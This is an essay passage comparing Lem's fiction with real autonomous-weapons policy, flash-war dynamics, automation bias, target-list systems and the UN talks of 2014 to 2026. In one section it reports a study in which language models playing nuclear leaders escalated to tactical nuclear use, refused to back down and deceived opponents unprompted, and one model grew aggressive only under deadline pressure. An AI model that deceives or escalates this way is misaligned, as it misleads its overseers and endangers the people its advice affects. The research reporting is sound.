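The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) notes that the policy doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, and that the phrase never appears in department policy. Under the revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

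The directive relies mainly on review. Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it, and a similar trio must approve it again before troops receive it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. Testers must also check that it works against an enemy who adapts.

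Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One is systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Another is semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This limit is ambiguous. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to destroy a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and it goes looking for them one by one, it isn't obvious whether the operator or the software has selected the targets.

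The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but according to Breaking Defense it set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the secrecy of the reviews, the waivers that officials can grant, and the fact that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones for years. Congress has since addressed part of this criticism. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision of the 2026 defence act on notification when officials waive the review.

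On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), criticizes earlier governments for slowing the adoption of AI with bureaucracy. It also requires military AI to be controllable, and its definition describes a person on the loop, with the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it where necessary.

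The Pentagon's rules for choosing targets have moved in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision that officials approved in April without announcing it. Previously, a person initiated each action. The revision describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. It also says this raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", so the extent of human control depends on which decisions it considers critical.

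### Flash wars

Lem warned about lightning-fast mistakes, a danger that Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, has named "flash war". In a flash war, the automated systems of two enemies react to each other so quickly that they start or widen a war before anyone can stop them. Scharre took the idea from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the American regulators, a fund's computer program was selling $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts at a rate that rose with trading volume. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell even faster. Prices plunged within minutes, then began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds.

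A smaller case shows the mechanism more exactly. In spring 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were letting programs set their prices for a biology textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One program always asked 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the other asked 1.2706 times its rival's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268,

and in ten days it went from about $2.2 million to $23.7 million. The same arithmetic applies to two armies whose systems answer every attack with *r* and *s* times its force. The fighting dies down if *rs* is less than 1 and keeps growing if *rs* is more than 1. So one restrained side is not always enough. A system that returns only 90 per cent of what it receives will still escalate against one that returns 120 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

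The booksellers' programs adjusted their prices once a day, so a biologist had time to notice and write about it. At one round per second, the price would have risen tenfold in ten seconds. The case shows that speed can be dangerous without chance, whereas Lem thought speed was dangerous because it gave power to chance. Each program did what its owner wanted, but neither owner had tested how the two would interact. Armies are even less able to run such a test, because they keep their software secret from the enemy. They also have no equivalent of an exchange's power to pause trading for five seconds.

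There is no confirmed case of a flash war. In a RAND war game published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, but the players were imagining what such systems would do. Armies could reduce the danger by letting machines shoot down missiles while leaving any counterattack to people, which sets *r* to zero for the automatic part of the exchange.

### Speed, jamming and fewer mistakes

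The case for autonomous weapons is strongest in defence, where the limit on human control comes from physics. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water cannot see a missile that flies at a height of 5 metres until the missile comes over the horizon, at a distance of about

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres.

A ship has about a minute and a half to stop a missile flying at 300 metres a second, and about half a minute if the missile is supersonic. A sailor might approve one interception in that time, but not thirty. Navies have therefore used guns that find and fire at missiles automatically, such as the American Phalanx, since about 1980. Few people object, because the guns shoot at machines and the alternative is to lose the crew.

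Jamming extends the argument to offensive weapons. If an army may only use weapons that stay in contact with an operator, its enemy can disable them by jamming their radio links, even when the army is defending its country against invasion. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without a radio link. Fibre-optic cables also avoid jamming and keep the pilot in control, but they limit how far a drone can fly.

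Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that machines could also behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and it needn't shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait until it is sure. The fair comparison is with soldiers' actual record, which includes some terrible mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its computer system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. If machines made fewer mistakes like this, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

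It is hard to know whether that condition holds. One counterexample is from 2003, when the crew of a Patriot battery trusted a machine that was wrong and destroyed a British Tornado. Nobody has yet shown in a real war that autonomous weapons attack fewer civilians than soldiers do. Even with the same error rate, machines and soldiers would not be equally safe, because copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. If a thousand soldiers each misjudge a situation 1 per cent of the time, they will make about ten mistakes in each situation, while a thousand copies of one program with the same average may make none in 99 situations and a thousand in the hundredth.

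Each army has good reason to speed up its decisions by removing people from them, because the other might do so. Once both have done it, neither has gained an advantage and both have less time to correct a mistake. Lem describes the same reasoning in the nuclear arms race.

### Mouthpieces of their computers

Lem's politicians lose power much more quietly than his officers. Already in the twentieth century they cannot follow everything that happens in their own countries, so they employ advisers, but the advisers of different parties contradict each other. The politicians bring in computers to help. Computer centres sort and prepare the data beforehand, which determines what the politicians conclude, although they think they draw their own conclusions. The parties then dismiss the human experts as unnecessary middlemen. Each party gets a main computer, which may become a minister when the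 party wins. Democracy turns into "computerocracy", although no computer wanted power.

Much of this would be true without computers. A minister who reads only one civil servant's summaries also becomes that person's mouthpiece. Advisers who disagree warn the minister that the matter is uncertain, and Lem's parties lose this warning when they dismiss the experts. They could keep it by consulting several computers, but in his account another computer settles the disagreement. As a concrete example, Lem describes the US Army, Navy and Air Force each hiding its weapons and its computer from the other two. This is a good joke about military rivalry, but it doesn't show a computer settling a disagreement.

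So the argument depends on whether people defer to a machine more than they should. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests and stop looking for evidence against it. People fail to act when the aid gives no warning, and they follow its wrong advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched instruments in a simulated cockpit. Those with a computer aid missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without one missed 3 per cent of the same events.

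Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect in a military setting in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024). Horowitz had overseen the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official. The two surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. To see when people would change their minds, the researchers gave some of them advice from an AI system and others advice from a human analyst, and described the adviser as either highly competent or less so.

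People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the machine's advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected reliance on the advice. Lem's politicians, who "knew nothing about anything", might have been too suspicious of their computers at first and become dependent on them after learning a little about AI. The participants were members of the public who identified planes in a survey, with nobody's life at stake, so the result may not apply to trained officers. Still, it suggests that deference to machines varies with what people know, whereas Lem makes deference look inevitable.

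### Lists of targets

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published the best-known account of automation bias in a recent war. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that rated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. They said that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and that the army used the list although checks had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that it was a man. The Israeli army denied this account. It said that the system was a database for comparing intelligence and that analysts examined every target independently.

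If the officers were right, 10 per cent of the list would be 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Every approval would have had a human in the loop, but he would have been close to what Lem calls a mouthpiece.

American forces have also used AI on a large scale. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions AI-powered systems in the operations in Venezuela and Iran, and Just Security notes that in Iran AI automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of a weapon. How much the people in charge checked is not public. Bloomberg's report on the new targeting rules also mentions the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but it doesn't connect the strike with AI. The Pentagon seems aware of the general danger, since the rules warn troops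 against relying too heavily on AI results without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report.

Software that draws up lists of targets falls largely outside the definitions in Directive 3000.09, which concern weapons, because it fires nothing. But it still selects the targets if the people who use its lists rarely reject a name.

### Language models in simulated crises

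Lem's computers advise on policy as well as targets, and researchers have begun to examine what language models would recommend. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, went further by having the models make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced its intentions and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

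The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model gave in or withdrew, however badly it was losing, though some reduced the violence for a while. The models also deceived each other without being instructed to. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This last result matters most for anyone who wants such a model as an adviser, because a short test under calm conditions would have made it look safe.

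We can learn less from the games about how a real crisis would go. There were only 21, the states were invented, and the models faced no real consequences. The models may also have written what would suit a dramatic story about a nuclear crisis. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers compare them with how people behave.

The "Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark", published in 2025 by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, came closer to testing models as advisers by giving seven of them 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended much more aggressive steps than others, and many tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States than to Russia or China. A minister who used only one model wouldn't see this, which is Lem's point about prepared material. But Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter showed in the same year that the problem can be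 at least partly corrected. They repeated an earlier war game in which models had tended to escalate, made two simple, non-technical changes to the set-up, and found far less escalation.

Governments might also have a reason to give up control on purpose. Lem mentions the "dead man's revenge", a country's automatic strike after its own destruction. Payne cites recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because people have less power to call it off. A threat that nobody can withdraw deters well, but somebody could set it off by mistake.

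### The party with the best computer

Some of Lem's political satire has already happened, in a mild form. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public contracts, which he said would make them free of corruption. Albanian ministers have to be human, so Rama formally took responsibility for it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, admitted in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a Swedish professor of AI ethics, replied that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Voters have shown little enthusiasm so far. At the British general election of 2024, a businessman who ran in Brighton as "AI Steve" and promised to follow an AI system that collected the public's opinions won 179 votes.

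Lem gives the real power in a computerocracy to the programmers, whose oath of loyalty doesn't work very well. The Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Claude's developer Anthropic, quarrelled over a similar problem in 2026. In January the department decided that companies must allow it "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions in February and March "unprecedented".

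Each side had an argument about democratic control. An elected government can object that a private company should not decide how the army fights, especially by changing software that soldiers depend on. The company can reply that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law hardly mentions autonomous weapons and the Pentagon writes the relevant policy itself. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or substantially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, unless it grants a waiver of at most a year.

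## Hidden attacks and arms talks that come too late

The politicians in "The Upside-Down Evolution" rely on computers to learn what is happening, and eventually they cannot tell whether their country is at war. Rain eats through factory roofs and power lines, cattle die, and a hurricane wrecks the coast. The cause may be pollution, bad luck or an enemy. Lem concludes that peace was war, and war peace. The phrase recalls George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but Lem rejects Orwell's explanation, in which a totalitarian state confuses people on purpose. In Lem's future, the confusion comes from technology that imitates nature too well.

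### Weather as a weapon

Investigators in the essay have little evidence, since nobody can interrogate a machine insect. Some people take the fact that disasters strike every country as proof that the disasters are natural, while others conclude that every country is attacking the others. A government may stage a disaster on its own territory and make it look so artificial that its citizens blame the enemy. One rich country sells poor ones cheap grain mixed with a drug that lowers sexual potency. Scientists spend more and more time on counter-espionage, and military academies teach "cryptocryptics", which deals with weapons so secret that nobody can tell them from natural events.

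Weather war had a real precedent in Operation Popeye. From 1967 to 1972, American planes secretly flew about 2,600 missions to seed clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnam's supply roads. The Defense Intelligence Agency guessed that rainfall had risen by up to 30 per cent in some places, but nobody could verify the figure. Even the attackers could not tell the rain they caused from ordinary rain, so Lem was right that such an attack can look natural. But a weapon is of little use if its owner can't tell whether it works. A newspaper columnist, rather than meteorologists, exposed the operation, and in 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and other states signed a convention against using the environment as a weapon.

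Another dispute of this kind was going on while Lem wrote. In September 1981 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that there was evidence of fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. Refugees had described a "yellow rain", and Washington accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using the poisons as weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen, and that the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. The researchers concluded that the "rain" was the feces of wild honeybees on mass flights, and they were caught in such a shower on a field trip to Thailand in 1984. The United States never withdrew the accusation.

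People made the opposite mistake about a Soviet disaster. In April 1979 more than sixty people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and two years later Meselson's team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

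Lem supports his claim by arguing that if natural and artificial protein do not differ, nobody can distinguish a misfortune that someone caused from one for which no one is to blame. This doesn't follow, because two identical molecules can have different histories, and a history leaves traces elsewhere, such as weather records, flight logs and people who talk. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to imitate a natural disaster and also remove the traces of everything he did to cause it.

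### The odds of an attack

Investigators who have to choose between an attack and an accident can express the problem in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if attack) / P(evidence if accident).

If an attack leaves exactly the same traces as an accident, as it would with Lem's perfect weapon, the fraction equals 1 and the evidence changes nobody's mind. A government suspects its neighbour after the storm exactly as much as it did before.

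The disguise is harder to keep up when the attacks continue. Suppose that a coast has an average of four severe storms a year, occurring at random, and that an enemy adds one more each year. After *t* years the enemy has added *t* storms, while the standard deviation of the number of natural storms is √(4t) = 2√t. One extra storm in the first year would not stand out. After 16 years the excess is two standard deviations, which would make a statistician suspicious, and after 36 years it is three. An enemy who added four storms a year would reach two standard deviations in one year.

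So a hidden war has to be mild or short. The calculation assumes that meteorologists know the natural average, which is harder to determine when the climate is changing. It also doesn't identify who is responsible.

### Drones nobody caught and cables somebody cut

Unidentified drones have caused this kind of doubt at European airports. In December 2018, reports of drones disrupted about a thousand flights at Gatwick, near London. Police arrested a couple who turned out not to be involved, and closed the case the next year without finding a culprit. When drone sightings shut Copenhagen airport for almost four hours in September 2025, the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it the most serious attack on the country's infrastructure so far. She said she could not rule out Russia, which denied involvement. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch later reviewed about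 sixty sightings across Europe and found solid evidence of a drone in only a few.

The governments Lem describes know that something has happened and ask who did it. At some of these airports, it is uncertain whether anything happened. After one alarm, people watch the sky more closely and report planes and stars as drones, so a hostile state could close several airports by flying drones over one of them. Closures could also spread this way without any hostile state being involved.

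Damage to seabed cables is easier to establish. Ships and fishing gear cause most of the 150 to 200 cable faults worldwide each year, so before any investigation, a new fault is probably an accident. But three cases in the Baltic Sea within ten weeks, each involving a ship that dragged its anchor, made many governments doubt that they were accidents.

| Date | Ship | Damage | Result of the inquiry |
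|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | *Yi Peng 3*, Chinese bulk carrier | two data cables | Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether the crew acted on purpose |
| December 2024 | *Eagle S*, tanker carrying Russian oil products | a power cable and four data cables between Finland and its neighbours | a Finnish court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, and prosecutors appealed |
| January 2025 | *Vezhen*, Bulgarian-owned bulk carrier | a data cable between Sweden and Latvia | the Swedish prosecutor blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship |

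Unlike Lem's untraceable weapons, the ships were quickly identified from tracking data, but investigators were unsure what the crew intended. Such doubt is enough to weaken deterrence, because a government that threatens to retaliate has to convince its allies, and often a court, that somebody attacked it. NATO responded in January 2025 by sending more ships and aircraft to watch the cables, which works against both sabotage and carelessness.

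The Covid-19 pandemic is closer to Lem's ambiguous epidemics. American intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but they disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident. In June 2025 an expert group of the World Health Organization said that it could not settle the question without records that China had not shared. The attackers Lem describes would also withhold such records.

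The blurring of war and peace that Lem describes has therefore happened, but mostly in low-level conflict. A large war, such as the one in Ukraine, is still easy to recognize as a war.

### Fear of being second

In Lem's essay, governments cannot negotiate an end to the hidden war. Statesmen, generals and arms companies put everything into new weapons out of "the ever-growing fear that someone else would be first", not by choice. Lem also mentions an older motive, the habit of calling for peace while trying to gain the upper hand, and it matters a great deal which of the two is stronger.

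Suppose that a state values mutual restraint at 4 points, being the only one with a new weapon at 3, an arms race at 2, and being the only one without it at 0. The state believes that its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and building the weapon is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3, so a state that prefers mutual restraint will still build if it is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint. If being the sole owner is worth 5 points instead of 3, building is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible *p*, so no amount of trust will make restraint the better choice. The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this difference in a 1978 article. Lem attributes the arms race more to fear than to ambition, which makes his pessimism harder to justify, because inspections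 can reduce fear by raising *p* but can't remove ambition.

The clearest recent statement of the fear is in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), a news report that explains the slow progress of the UN talks on autonomous weapons with the remark that "no country wants to come second".

### The suspicious offer

Lem's next reason is that an offer to give up a weapon makes the other side think the negotiator has a newer one. This had already happened almost exactly as he describes, though he could not have known it in 1983. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty had no inspections that could have shown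 them they were wrong.

An offer to disarm is more convincing when the side making it has to give something up. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side's inspectors monitored the other, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, saying Russia had built a new missile that violated it. Lem's suspicion came true in the end, but the treaty had kept a class of nuclear weapons out of Europe for three decades.

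Such treaties also depend on counting weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in harbour, but a shipping container could hide a million of the tiny drones that Russell fears. Lem's synsects would make counting hopeless too, though he never says that small weapons cannot be counted. Software is the greater difficulty today, because an inspector could take a drone apart without learning whether an operator has to approve its targets, and the owner could change that requirement with an update the next day.

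### Treaties against generations

Lem's last and most original reason is that arms talks take too long. His narrator has seen a mathematical model, the "general theory of conflicts", which proves that such talks cannot produce results. No such proof exists, but the argument is clear. If reaching an agreement takes longer than inventing a weapon that changes the situation, the agreement is out of date when the negotiators sign it. Lem compares this to the ancients debating a ban on "Greek fire", the Byzantine incendiary weapon, until Berthold Schwarz, the legendary German inventor of gunpowder, made the ban pointless.

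A simple model makes the argument exact. Negotiators begin work on the day a weapon appears and need *T* years to reach a treaty that is in force. A new generation replaces the weapon every *G* years. The treaty is then useful for

G − T

years, or not at all if *T* is at least as large as *G*. A treaty that takes 10 years to ban a weapon that lasts 25 will be useful for 15. If the weapon lasts only 5 years, the same treaty comes into force just as the third generation appears.

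Lem assumes that a treaty covers only the generation that the negotiators had in front of them. If its wording is broad enough to cover *b* generations, the treaty is useful for

bG − T

years. With a new generation every 5 years, a treaty that takes 10 years and covers four generations is useful for another 10. Negotiators don't have to work faster than engineers if they can write a definition that engineers cannot easily escape. Lem's own way out, the treaty that moves all weapons to the Moon, works for this reason, since it applies to every weapon whatever its design.

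A broadly worded ban fails if states stop accepting it. In 1899 the great powers agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". That wording covered the aeroplane four years before the Wright brothers flew one. But the ban ran for only five years, and several great powers refused to sign a new one in 1907. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911.

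### Blinding lasers and poison gas

The ban on blinding lasers is the best example of a treaty agreed in time. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, when lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight were still in development. States banned them in October 1995. A Chinese firm had offered a portable model for sale that year, and the Pentagon had just cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. But no army had yet used such weapons on a large scale, and none is known to have done so since.

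The ban succeeded partly because it restricted little. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and blinding someone by accident does not violate it. Few generals needed the weapon they lost, but they have much more use for a drone that can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better answer to Lem, because it dealt with weapons that armies had used and were still improving. Serious work on it began in 1980 and it came into force in 1997, so *T* was about 17 years. New families of nerve agent had appeared every fifteen or twenty years since the 1930s. By Lem's reasoning the treaty should have been obsolete when it took effect, and in one respect it was, because its lists of controlled chemicals did not include the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed during the negotiations.

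But the lists are only a guide for inspectors. The ban applies to every toxic chemical unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks can legally hold chlorine to treat water, for example, but using it in a bomb is illegal. The ban already covered Novichoks when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, although the lists didn't include them until June 2020. There is no obvious limit to how many generations of chemical weapons the treaty covers, because the ban doesn't depend on which chemicals anyone has invented.

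An up-to-date law is not necessarily effective. Britain blamed the Salisbury attack on Russia, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia denied it. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine. But by July 2023 the member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

### Twelve years in Geneva

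The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the convention already covers blinding lasers, so the diplomats had a precedent. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in 2014. A formal group of government experts started work in 2017, but it could adopt nothing without consensus. In 2023 the group received the task of writing the elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

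That October UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, also took up the subject. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on it every year since.

| Year | For | Against | What the resolution asked for |
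|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | a report from the secretary-general |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | negotiations |

The whole Assembly then votes again, and its totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024, the 161 votes in committee became 166 in the full Assembly, according to Klare in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The year before, the total was 152, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Support has stayed about level while the requests have become more demanding. Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted that 42 states were ready by September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The peace organisation WILPF reported that the number rose from over 40 to over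 70 during the group's session in March 2026.

The opposition has become stronger. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against the next two. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the other countries that voted no in 2026. China abstained. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'"), the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's ambiguity calculated because the country says it will support a binding treaty when conditions are ripe.

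Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) quotes the 2025 resolution's mention of "the risk of an emerging arms race". The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 sponsors, none of them among the largest military powers.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts finished on time, adopting their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations. The Red Cross wanted a binding treaty within a year. The United States proposed five years of talks about voluntary guidelines.

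Boursorama's *Accord à la conférence de l'ONU vers un possible encadrement international* ("Agreement at the UN conference on a possible international framework") reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, especially the European Union, which forced delegates to continue informally. Late on the last night, fifteen delegates went to a staircase to talk quietly. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate" but agreed to "elaborate".

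The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that the member states gave themselves two years to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be binding. The article puts the number of countries in favour of binding rules at around 100, while Stop Killer Robots counts 130, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Either number would be a large majority, but a majority can't decide anything under this convention.

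The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, agreed and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Campaigners were much less pleased, and one called it a "nothing burger". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, made Lem's argument when he said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

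### Whether the talks are already out of date

If the experts' work leads to a treaty in 2028, it will have taken 14 years from the first meeting. The laser ban came into force almost three years after its adoption, so *T* is probably about 17. In Ukraine, drones that pilots steered by radio gave way within about two years to models guided by fibre-optic cable or, for the last stretch, by software, and some newer ones can reportedly choose targets themselves. If a generation lasts one year, a treaty needs to cover more than 17 generations to be useful, so a ban on particular models would come too late.

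The experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. It does not try to ban particular models, and the definition applies regardless of a weapon's size, its materials or whether it uses AI. Members had agreed on the wording only provisionally, but diplomats could have used almost the same words about the Israeli Harpy in 2014, and they would still fit a drone of 2026, after twelve years of talks.

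The delay has done harm that Lem's argument leaves out. In 2014 few armies had autonomous weapons, and most states would have lost nothing by giving them up. Since then the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have made cheap drones essential, and jamming has given armies a strong reason to let them fly without human control. Armies never came to depend on blinding lasers in this way. Each year of talks improves the text little, if at all, but makes more governments unwilling to sign it.

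The ban on chemical weapons is also a limited precedent. Almost every state agrees that using poison to kill soldiers is illegitimate, so a ban defined by purpose has a clear meaning. Most states accept guns that shoot down missiles automatically, but they disagree about which other autonomous weapons are acceptable. Thöni said the new talks have to separate weapons that the law of war forbids from those that need only regulation. The Red Cross suggests banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or attack people directly. A ban on machines that attack people would not go out of date, but it would require a definition of meaningful human control.

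It would also bring back the problem of attribution. After an explosion, investigators can often identify the type of drone, but the wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. A UN panel left this unclear in its account of the Kargu drones in Libya. A treaty could require armies to record who approved each attack, but the army under suspicion would keep those records.

Some observers want supporters to leave the convention and write their own treaty. Canada did this with anti-personnel mines, and the process took 14 months, from the first conference in October 1996 to the signing ceremony in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. By early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Leaving out the reluctant states makes *T* much smaller, but it does little to reduce the fear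 of being second.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. In November 2024 their presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

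These arrangements ban nothing, so new weapons can't make them obsolete. An incident channel might help with Lem's other problem, telling an accident from an attack. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. Guilty and innocent governments alike would use such a line to deny an attack. The line is most useful after a real accident, when the country responsible can send records that a saboteur would have to forge.

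## The treaty that sends the arms race to the Moon

The Geneva Agreement in *Peace on Earth* avoids the problem of slow arms talks by regulating where weapons may be kept, regardless of their type. Every country gives up its weapons on Earth and leaves their further development to machines on the Moon.

Lem gives two explanations of why the great powers signed the treaty. Tichy remembers that they had run out of money, because cleverer weapons cost more and a single fighting machine cost as much as a jet. Meslant, whose military history Tichy reads, attributes the signing to the futility of arms talks. Tichy is the less reliable source, since he is trying to recall the treaty with only half his brain.

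### The rules

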